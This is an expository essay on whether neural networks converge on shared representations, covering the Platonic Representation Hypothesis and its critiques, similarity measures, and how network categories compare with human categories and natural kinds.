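Two representations are hard to compare directly because one network may use 768 numbers per item and another 4,096, with no known match between individual numbers. Researchers therefore compare which items each network represents as similar. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, they found the k most similar items in each network and counted how many appeared on both lists. The score is the average count divided by k, so it lies between 0 and 1.

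Suppose an image network receives photographs of five animals, a language model receives their names, and k is 2:

| Item | Nearest two in the image network | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | horse, pig | pig, lobster | 1 |
| horse | cow, pig | cow, pig | 2 |
| pig | horse, cow | cow, lobster | 1 |
| crab | lobster, pig | lobster, pig | 2 |
| lobster | crab, pig | crab, pig | 2 |

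The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. They differ on cows and pigs, perhaps because the language model's training text often mentions these animals as food.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places by measuring how much the models agreed on each photograph's 10 nearest neighbors. They also counted how many of 19 other image tasks each model could do well. Models that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than models that did well on few.

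Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models from three families, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, and the trend was roughly linear. CLIP, which had learned from captions, aligned with language models more closely than other vision models did, though fine-tuning it on ImageNet reduced this alignment. The highest scores were only about 0.16, meaning that the two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

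### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three arguments for expecting convergence. First, every task a network must do rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a hundred tasks than suit ten. Second, if there is one best representation, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small networks may settle on different approximations. Third, a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways but tends to find a simple one (simplicity bias), as the experiments with random weights suggest, and there are fewer simple solutions than complicated ones.

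All three arguments narrow the set of likely representations, but none shows that only one remains. The capacity argument assumes a single best representation. The simplicity argument depends on a measure of simplicity, and different solutions may be simple for networks with different architectures or encodings.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized case in which convergence follows mathematically. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. With enough data and a suitable network, the similarity of the representations of a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

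log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If snow appears in 10 per cent of scenes, polar bears in 1 per cent and both in 0.8 per cent, they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is log 8, or about 2.1. If every picture corresponds to exactly one description and every description to exactly one picture, the probabilities are the same for both, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions learn the same similarities.

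Real pictures and texts don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask, for example, how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models, as expected if missing information limits the agreement. They also found that arranging colours by how often they occur together in photographs gives roughly the same layout as arranging colour words by how often they occur together in text.

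### Similarity that arises by chance

Unrelated networks also share some neighbours by chance. If an item's k neighbours in each network were drawn at random from the other n − 1 items, each neighbour in one network would also be a neighbour in the other with probability k/(n − 1), which is therefore the expected score. In the example with five animals, this is 2/4 = 0.5, which makes the score of 0.8 less impressive. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the number of Wikipedia pairs, it is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is far above chance, though still far below 1.

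Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), have a less convenient chance level. CKA is roughly the correlation between two tables, one for each network, that list the similarities between all pairs of items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, ICML 2026) shows that such scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated.

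Part of the increase comes from width, the number of values in each representation. Random vectors with many values are almost perpendicular. In each table, every item is then similar only to itself, so the two tables match even though the networks have nothing in common. Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer and a 24-layer network give 288 comparisons, and doubling both depths gives 1,152, so the highest score arising by chance tends to increase with depth.

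Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs. They assign each picture a random caption, repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. The threshold τ is a score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. An observed score s above the threshold becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

and a score below the threshold becomes zero. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. The corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

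The networks' representations became more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, because two networks with the same distances between all items must also have the same neighbours, but not the other way round. Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred to compare neighbours partly because a measure of alignment may not need to capture exactly how dissimilar two very different items are.

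*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests why two networks might place the same items near each other even when the exact distances differ. In its model, each item has a few attributes, and its representation is a weighted sum of one vector per attribute, plus noise. A husky and a wolf might share "furry" and "four-legged", while a tractor has neither. Distances may differ because the two networks can weight the attributes differently, but if noise and interference between the vectors are small, items that share many attributes will be neighbours in both. The model takes the list of attributes as given. An emerald examined before t is both green and grue, and the model provides no way to decide which of the two belongs on the list.

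### Replies from September and October 2026

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that Gröger and colleagues compared two measures that differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is a global measure that uses them. To separate these differences, You, Jang and colleagues added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each pair of networks, they found each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length, and counted the links the two trees shared. This overlap generally grew with model ability, even after calibration. When they also required the linked items to be about equally far apart in both networks, the trend weakened for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that networks converge on which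 items are related, globally as well as locally, but much less on the distances between them.

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned this evidence in *From Plato to Aristotle*. When all distances differ, a minimum spanning tree must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they examined, these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two trees shared, so the new measure mostly repeats a local one. The networks also shared more of the remaining links than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

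They also argue that the calibration by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a global trend. For CKA, the average score of a shuffled pairing at one pair of layers is

√(p₁ p₂) / (n − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two layers use. With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.05 if both layers use 50 dimensions and about 0.20 if both use 200. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if the highest real score came from a different pair. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the order reverses.

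Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA score with each vision model:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the scores grew faster than the thresholds. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any model family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

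This seems a fair conclusion, though their own evidence is limited. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically reliable trend, and one of their predictions about LLaMA-1 failed. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values before scaling each vector to the same length. Without the cap, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours. Agreement about neighbours has held up better after calibration than agreement about distances, but whether it grows with model size can depend on how the activations are prepared.

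Measured agreement also depends on the size of the test set. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on much larger sets of pictures and captions unless k grows in proportion. In their own test with k = 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. This is partly because a larger set contains closer neighbours, so the test requires finer distinctions. With 256 photographs, two networks may agree if both place dogs near dogs, but with 16,384 they may have to agree on which of many similar dogs are closest. Chance agreement also falls, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score was about twice chance in the small set and 14 times chance in the large one. Vision and language models therefore share broad groupings much more than fine ones.

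### Shared data, shared architecture or a shared world

If networks do converge, it may be because they learned from similar data rather than because they captured the structure of the world. That data reflects people's choices about what to photograph and write about, and many developers collect it from the same web. Similar architectures may also make networks resemble each other, since most recent vision and language models are transformers.

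Some of Huh and colleagues' results fit the data explanation. Of their 78 vision models, 61 were convolutional networks, many of them trained on synthetic images, so some of the models that solved few tasks may have had unusual representations because they learned from unusual pictures. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and models trained to represent text agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the disagreement. The error in a statistical estimate shrinks with sample size at the same rate. But word frequency depends on what people write, and the result would look the same whether the models were learning about the world or only about human writing.

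There is also evidence for the architecture explanation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. By this measure, training made the networks less alike. Some of the similarity between untrained networks may come from their inputs, because sentences with many words in common may stay similar even after passing through random weights. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models, some of which process text only from left to right while others use the words on both sides of each word. By CKA, this architectural difference predicted similarity better than the company that made a model or the origin of its training data. However, the study included only four models,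 and its results were unclear when similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours.

Three kinds of experiment would separate these explanations:

| Networks compared | If shared data explain convergence | If shared architecture does | If structure in the world does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, simulated worlds with different regularities | different | similar | different |
| Different architectures, same data | similar | different | similar |
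| Different architectures, same world recorded in unrelated ways | different | different | similar |

The third experiment is the most informative because only the world explanation predicts similarity. Comparing vision and language models comes closest to it, since pictures and text are very different records. Similarity between these models is harder to explain by architecture alone, because nothing in an untrained network connects a photograph with its caption. But people produced both records, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things.

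A better test would compare a network trained on footage from continuously running cameras with a network of a different architecture trained on, say, recordings from touch sensors. The result might still be ambiguous because, as Huh and colleagues note, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. The two networks might therefore agree only in part even if both had learned the structure of the world.

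### What shared representations are about

Even if such experiments found convergence, Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, agreement among networks would not determine what they represent. They use a problem that Jerry Fodor also raised, with the example of a frog. Suppose a pattern of activation occurs whenever a network receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives a picture of a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs, in which case the network is wrong about the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case the network is right both times. A second network with the same pattern would respond to the same pictures, so finding it would not show which of the two the pattern represents.

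Many philosophers answer Fodor by saying that a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system deal with dogs. Older versions of this theory derive the function from evolution, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows it to come from learning and design too, so the theory can apply to neural networks. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers should study how the rest of a network uses a representation, which similarity scores do not measure.

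This objection applies to the claim that networks recover reality itself. It does not affect the weaker claim, which Landau and Keren also recognize, that networks converge on the same statistics of their observations. But those statistics include accidental associations as well as stable ones. In the idealized case that Huh and colleagues describe, networks represent polar bears as close to snow because the two occur together. Every network that learned this similarity perfectly would have the association that probably helps make CLIP worse at recognizing polar bears on grass.

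### Different rules from the same representation

A shared representation would not determine how a network classifies new cases. Suppose two networks trained in the gem laboratory represent each photograph by the same two numbers. One is 1 for a green stone and −1 for a blue one, and the other is 1 for a white tray and −1 for a black one. Every similarity measure gives these networks the highest possible score. If one network's last layer uses only the stone's number and the other's uses only the tray's, both networks label every training photograph correctly but disagree about an emerald on a black tray.

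Real networks show a similar gap between what they represent and what they do. AlexNet's activations contained more information about shape than about texture, yet its answers favoured texture. The hundred copies of BERT started fine-tuning from the same pretrained representation but came to treat word order differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models' representations are similar mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer. It also finds that the representations are most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails.

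Networks that compute the same rule can also have different representations. Suppose a network computes its output by multiplying its representation h by a matrix of weights W. For any invertible matrix V, a network with representation Vh and weights WV⁻¹ gives the same output for every input. In the gem laboratory, doubling the tray's number and halving its weight changes no label, but it moves photographs with different trays farther apart in the representation and may change which ones are neighbours. This limits the argument from tasks, because if a network does every task by multiplying its representation by weights, adding more tasks doesn't determine whether that representation is h or Vh.

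Shi and colleagues tested this with a simple linear network that compresses and reconstructs its input. They trained it repeatedly from different starting points and compared the runs in pairs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs met their standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however many training examples they used. With the penalty, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upward. The penalty, an inductive bias, therefore produced a convergence that more data alone did not. The result does not fully carry over to larger networks. Image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, which Shi and colleagues had not expected.

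Convergence could make networks' errors more alike, since a feature that is easy to use in a shared representation would be easy for all of them to use. But it would not determine whether a network learns "green" or "grue". A representation that includes a stone's colour and the date of its first examination supports both rules, so every emerald seen so far could have the same nearest neighbours in two networks' representations, and the networks could still predict different colours for the first emerald found after t.

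## Whether network categories match human ones and natural kinds

Suppose we ask a child and a mineralogist to pick the odd one out of a ruby, a blue sapphire and an aquamarine. The child will probably pick the ruby, because the other two stones are blue. The mineralogist may pick the aquamarine, because it is beryl, while ruby and sapphire are both corundum. Most people would recognize the child's grouping, but the mineralogist's is closer to a natural kind, because knowing which mineral a stone is lets one infer its hardness and density without testing it.

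Even if networks converge on one representation, it could resemble the child's grouping, the mineralogist's or neither. Experiments can test whether networks group things as people do. It is harder to test whether either grouping follows natural kinds, and most of the work on that question comes from philosophy and probability theory.

### Choosing the odd one out

Psychologists often measure similarity with triplets like the one above. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car. The participant decides which two are most alike, leaving the third as the odd one out. Nobody tells participants which respects matter, so their choices show which ones they use.

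Many of these experiments use THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, from aardvarks to zucchini. The objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, and people have judged 4.7 million of them. To summarize the judgements, researchers give each object a short list of numbers, none of them negative, one for each "dimension". The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The probability that a person pairs objects i and j, leaving out k, is then

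P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

If S is 2 for the suit and the car, 1 for the suit and the flamingo, and 0.5 for the flamingo and the car, the flamingo is the odd one out 63 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and people then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 human dimensions, including "animal-related", "food-related", "red" and "tubular".

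Many of the objects are manufactured, such as suits, and hardly anyone thinks suits form a natural kind. The task therefore measures agreement with people and provides little evidence about natural kinds.

### Similar choices, different dimensions

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave triplets of objects to two older models. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers derived 66 dimensions from each model's choices and used them to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 broad categories. They sorted 83.4 per cent of the objects correctly with GPT-3.5's dimensions and 78.3 per cent with Gemini's, compared with 87.1 per cent with dimensions derived from human choices. Guessing would get about 10 per cent right.

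All three sets included dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only the human set had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things. The models had some narrower dimensions that the human set lacked, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can recognize vegetables but may treat them as food when they compare objects.

How closely a model agrees with people about which objects are similar also depends on how the model's judgments are measured. On 48 objects, the similarities that Du and colleagues inferred from the choices of an open model, Qwen2-VL, correlated with human ones at 0.70, but those computed from its internal activations correlated at only 0.42. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found a larger discrepancy in an earlier language model. The model's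 triplet choices accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the distances between objects inferred from human triplet choices, while its ratings of pairs of objects accounted for 14 per cent. People's answers were much more consistent across methods.

Image classifiers also differ from people in which images they treat as similar. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 for each triplet of images and took the least similar image as the network's choice. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices and 68 from the human judgements. The network's and people's overall similarities correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions at up to 0.80.

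Raters who did not know which dimensions came from the network judged most human dimensions to be about meaning, while more of the network's were about appearance or a mix of the two. Even dimensions that looked alike could differ. The network's "animal" dimension was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. The network and the people also made many of the same choices for different reasons. Different categories can therefore produce the same choices, just as different rules can fit the same training data.

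GPT-3.5 thus seems to rely less on appearance than people do, and VGG-16 seems to rely on it more. Their training material probably explains much of this, since text often leaves out what an object looks like and photographs leave out what people use it for. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words and found that text-trained models did not recover the features that depend on the senses and movement. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that image models agree better with people when trained on captions or on sets of labelled pictures that are larger and more varied than ImageNet. Agreement was good for food and animals but weak for sports equipment and royal objects.

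The features that networks share are often ones that people can name. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, derived 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how often each dimension recurred in the others. Raters found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but only 4 per cent of the most shared. Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better. This is some evidence that people and networks pick up the same structure. But the rarely shared dimensions mattered just as much to which images the models represent as similar, and a pattern that raters cannot name may still be real.

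### Robins, penguins and unrecognizable pictures

Two learners can have the same categories but disagree about which members are typical. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares language models' categories with people's. The broad categories largely match, but the models capture differences in typicality poorly. These differences affect projection because people extend a new property more readily from a typical member. They are more likely to expect that other birds can catch a disease after learning that robins can than after learning that penguins can.

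In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested agreement in a different way, using model metamers. They started with noise and adjusted it until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those produced by a real photograph or sound. From that layer on, the network treats the two inputs as the same. When the researchers matched one of the later layers, people usually could not recognize the result. Metamers are thus the reverse of adversarial examples, which look almost unchanged to people but are classified differently by the network. Many metamers were also unrecognizable to other networks, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks detect.

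People recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily. A newer study, *MAME*, used people's responses to guide the search for indistinguishable images. It found closer agreement between people and a convolutional network on high-level features than on low-level ones, which it describes as consistent with work on robust networks. A network can therefore label ordinary objects as people do and still include things in its categories that no person would, and tests that use only ordinary photographs cannot detect this difference.

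### Training networks on human similarity

Designers can also train a network to group things more as people do. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) adjusted the representation of a large vision model to predict the 4.7 million THINGS judgements from 12,340 people, including how uncertain people were. They then used this "teacher" model to generate judgements for ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce them.

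They tested the models on three kinds of new human judgements. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model picked the same odd one out as most people. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

| Images in the triplet | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| From within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
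| Two from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The models can exceed the agreement among people because their target is the majority's choice, which individuals often reject. The largest gains were on broad categories. Before the training, one classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed lizards near other animals.

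The models also generalized better. Given a single labelled example of each class in ten collections of images, four models improved in accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs often mislead classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Human judgements of similarity seem to provide a useful inductive bias for these tasks. But people chose the classes in these tests, so a model that groups things as people do has an advantage whether or not the classes are natural kinds. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgements contain mistakes and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

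### All bears, bears and some bears

Similarity judgements are at most indirect evidence about projection. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, tested projection more directly by giving vision-language models an invented fact about a category and asking whether it applied to one member. For example, a model was told that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have the T9 hormone, then shown a picture of a bear and asked whether that bear had it. In a 2002 experiment, adults and children from the age of four had extended such properties most readily after "all", less after the plain plural and least after "some".

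The researchers first checked whether the models could recognize the objects and understood "all" and "some". Only two of the ten models passed, both versions of Qwen3-VL. Both showed the human ordering across 50 categories of living things and 50 of other objects. The middle layers of the larger model represented sentences with "every" similarly to sentences with "all", so the model was not just reacting to particular words.

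The result shows that these models take account of how wording limits a generalization, but not that they favour projectible categories, because every question concerned an ordinary category and the step from "all bears" to one bear is deduction. To test for that preference, one could compare "bears" with an artificial category, such as "bears photographed before May and foxes photographed later". One could tell the model that several members of each category have the hormone, then check whether it extends the property more readily to the remaining bears than to the remaining members of the artificial category. Even if it did, it might have learned the preference from text written by people who share it.

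### Properties held together by causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd's influential account of natural kinds suits cases without a single defining feature, such as biological species. On his account, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some causal mechanism. Robins share a size, a song and a way of nesting because they interbreed, descend from common ancestors and develop in similar ways. No one property is essential, so a robin that never sings is still a robin. Boyd called such kinds homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature stable.

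The account explains why kinds support induction. If the mechanism that gave the observed robins their properties also operates in other robins, they will probably have those properties too. The account also gives a reason to distrust grue, because no known mechanism makes an emerald blue if nobody examines it before t. This does not refute Goodman completely, since people learned about mechanisms from past cases and could describe them in grue-like terms. But the question is now about causes rather than words, and scientists can often investigate causes.

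A mechanism that keeps properties together may operate only in some places. In the gem laboratory, the staff's habit of putting emeralds on white trays is such a mechanism, so the link between green stones and white trays is reliable only inside the laboratory. A designer needs to know where a category's mechanism operates to know how far the category will project, and the training images alone may not show this.

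The philosopher Carl Craver has objected that the world alone does not determine which mechanisms count as the same, so human interests influence the choice of kinds. Boyd accepted part of this, since he thought kinds depend on the purposes of a science as well as on the causal structure it studies. A network trained to sort gems for a jeweller and one trained to identify minerals might then group the same stones differently and both be correct.

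### Whether clustering algorithms discover kinds

A clustering algorithm divides unlabelled data into groups. In one common method, k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Since nobody labels the data, one might hope that the groups reflect divisions that exist in the world.

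The philosopher David Watson defended a version of this idea in 2023, claiming that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". He allowed for more than one correct set of groups, since a coarse division and a fine one can each be the right answer to a different question. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) reconstructs the argument that followed.

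Tom Sterkenburg objected that the algorithm needs a measure of distance, and that choosing this measure is the main task. Goodman's predicates show how much the resulting division depends on that choice. Suppose t has passed and we have a collection of green and blue stones, some of which were examined before t. Each stone has two coordinates. The first is 2 for green and −2 for blue, and the second is 1 if the stone was examined before t and −1 otherwise. With k = 2, the best division separates green stones from blue ones. If the first coordinate is instead 2 for grue and −2 for bleen, the same algorithm separates grue stones from bleen ones. Doubling the first coordinate would leave either division unchanged, but multiplying the second by four would make the algorithm separate the stones examined before t from the rest.

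Sterkenburg also argued that clustering has no clear standard of success, and cited a proof that no ideal clustering algorithm exists. The best-known result of this kind, by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, concerns three plausible requirements:

- Changing the unit of distance should not change the groups.
- Every possible division should be the right one for some set of distances.
- Moving members of a group closer together and moving different groups farther apart should not change the groups.

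Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three.

Watson replied that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm. He argued that supervised learning also depends on such choices, and nobody thinks this disqualifies it. He agreed that many algorithms produce far-fetched groups and claimed only that some algorithms identify kinds. To judge the groups, he suggested checking whether they are stable, meaning that they reappear in new samples, and whether they generalize.

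Mollema thinks Sterkenburg and Watson both go too far. He says Sterkenburg overlooks that an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate a kind, and that what counts as a kind is an empirical question. Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so loose that almost any mental process would make his claim true. Everyday words may not follow kinds at all. People call many liquids containing much besides H₂O "water" because it is useful to do so.

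Sterkenburg's argument about what the algorithm contributes is the stronger one. Counting the distance measure as part of the algorithm does not explain why one measure is better than another. Stability doesn't explain it either, because the laboratory's groups of stones and trays would reappear in every new sample taken there. Watson's other standard is more promising if it means generalizing to new circumstances. One could test this by moving the stones to other trays and seeing which properties stay together, as Boyd's account also suggests.

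### Natural latents

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason why different learners might independently find the same categories. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a system don't affect things far away. For example, someone across the room from a jar of gas can predict nearly everything relevant from its temperature and pressure, without knowing what each molecule is doing. Wentworth suggests that many human concepts refer to summaries like these, and that a wide range of learners would discover them.

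He and David Lorell made part of this precise with the idea of a natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observations. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Independence.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
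- **Recovery.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and somebody flips it 1,000 times. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the last 500 flips from the first 500. Someone who doesn't know it can infer it from either half, since going by the majority of those 500 flips gives the wrong value less than once in 100,000 cases. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent. With only 20 flips, going by the majority in either half would give the wrong value about 27 per cent of the time, so the recovery condition would fail.

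If two learners each have a natural latent for the same observations, Λ for one and Λ′ for the other, the two latents must carry the same information. Given Λ, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Λ′ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But these two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ determines Λ′. By the same argument, Λ′ determines Λ, so the learners differ only in how they label the values. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

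The result assumes that a natural latent exists, and for many sets of observations none does. It also assumes that both learners divide the observations into the same parts and assign them the same probabilities. Assuming the same probabilities removes most of Goodman's problem. If two people expect the same colours after t, but one describes them as green and the other as grue, then by the theorem any natural latents they use can be translated into each other. If they expect different colours, the theorem does not apply and gives no reason to prefer either expectation.

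A natural latent can also include a shortcut. Let X₁ be the colour of the stone in a laboratory photograph and X₂ the colour of the tray. The variable with the values "green stone on white tray" and "blue stone on black tray" meets both conditions exactly. But it doesn't determine whether a network should use the stone's colour or the tray's. In a photograph of an emerald on a black tray, the stone would indicate the first value and the tray would indicate the second.

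Observations from more places would help, because outside the laboratory the tray no longer reveals anything about the stone, while the stone's density, hardness and crystal shape still indicate its mineral. If the mineral's structure causes each of these properties separately, it will come close to meeting both conditions for a natural latent. Boyd's kinds may therefore often be natural latents, at least when the observations cover enough different circumstances. The claims that real networks learn such variables and that most human concepts correspond to them are still hypotheses.

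### What agreement with people is worth

A language model learns from text whose writers had already divided the world into animals, food and furniture, so its agreement with human categories is weaker evidence that they are natural than an independent learner's agreement would be. Suppose the model would adopt a common human category 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the category followed a natural kind. Its agreement would then not change the odds that the category is natural. If a learner without access to human categories adopted 80 per cent of the natural ones and 20 per cent of the others, its agreement would multiply the odds by four.

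No network in these experiments is fully independent of people in this sense, but some depend on them less than others. Among the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, a classifier trained on human labels agreed with people on 36.1 per cent of the triplets from broadly different categories. DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels, agreed on 57.4 per cent before any training on human judgements, so copying labels can't explain all the agreement. However, the comparison was not controlled, and people still chose the photographs.

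Comparisons with brains have a similar limitation, because a brain scan records how people respond to the world. The results of these comparisons are also disputed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-imaging studies and concludes that models and brains may share abstract structure. But one of those studies found that larger models' apparent advantage in matching brains shrinks or reverses when researchers control for the length of the models' representations.

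A network meant to sort photographs as customers would should be judged by how well it agrees with people, whatever the source of that agreement. Testing whether a category is a natural kind requires checking whether it predicts properties that nobody used to form it. A network trained only on photographs might group sapphire with aquamarine, and a child would agree. A hardness test would instead support a mineralogist's grouping of sapphire with ruby, because those two are equally hard and aquamarine is softer.
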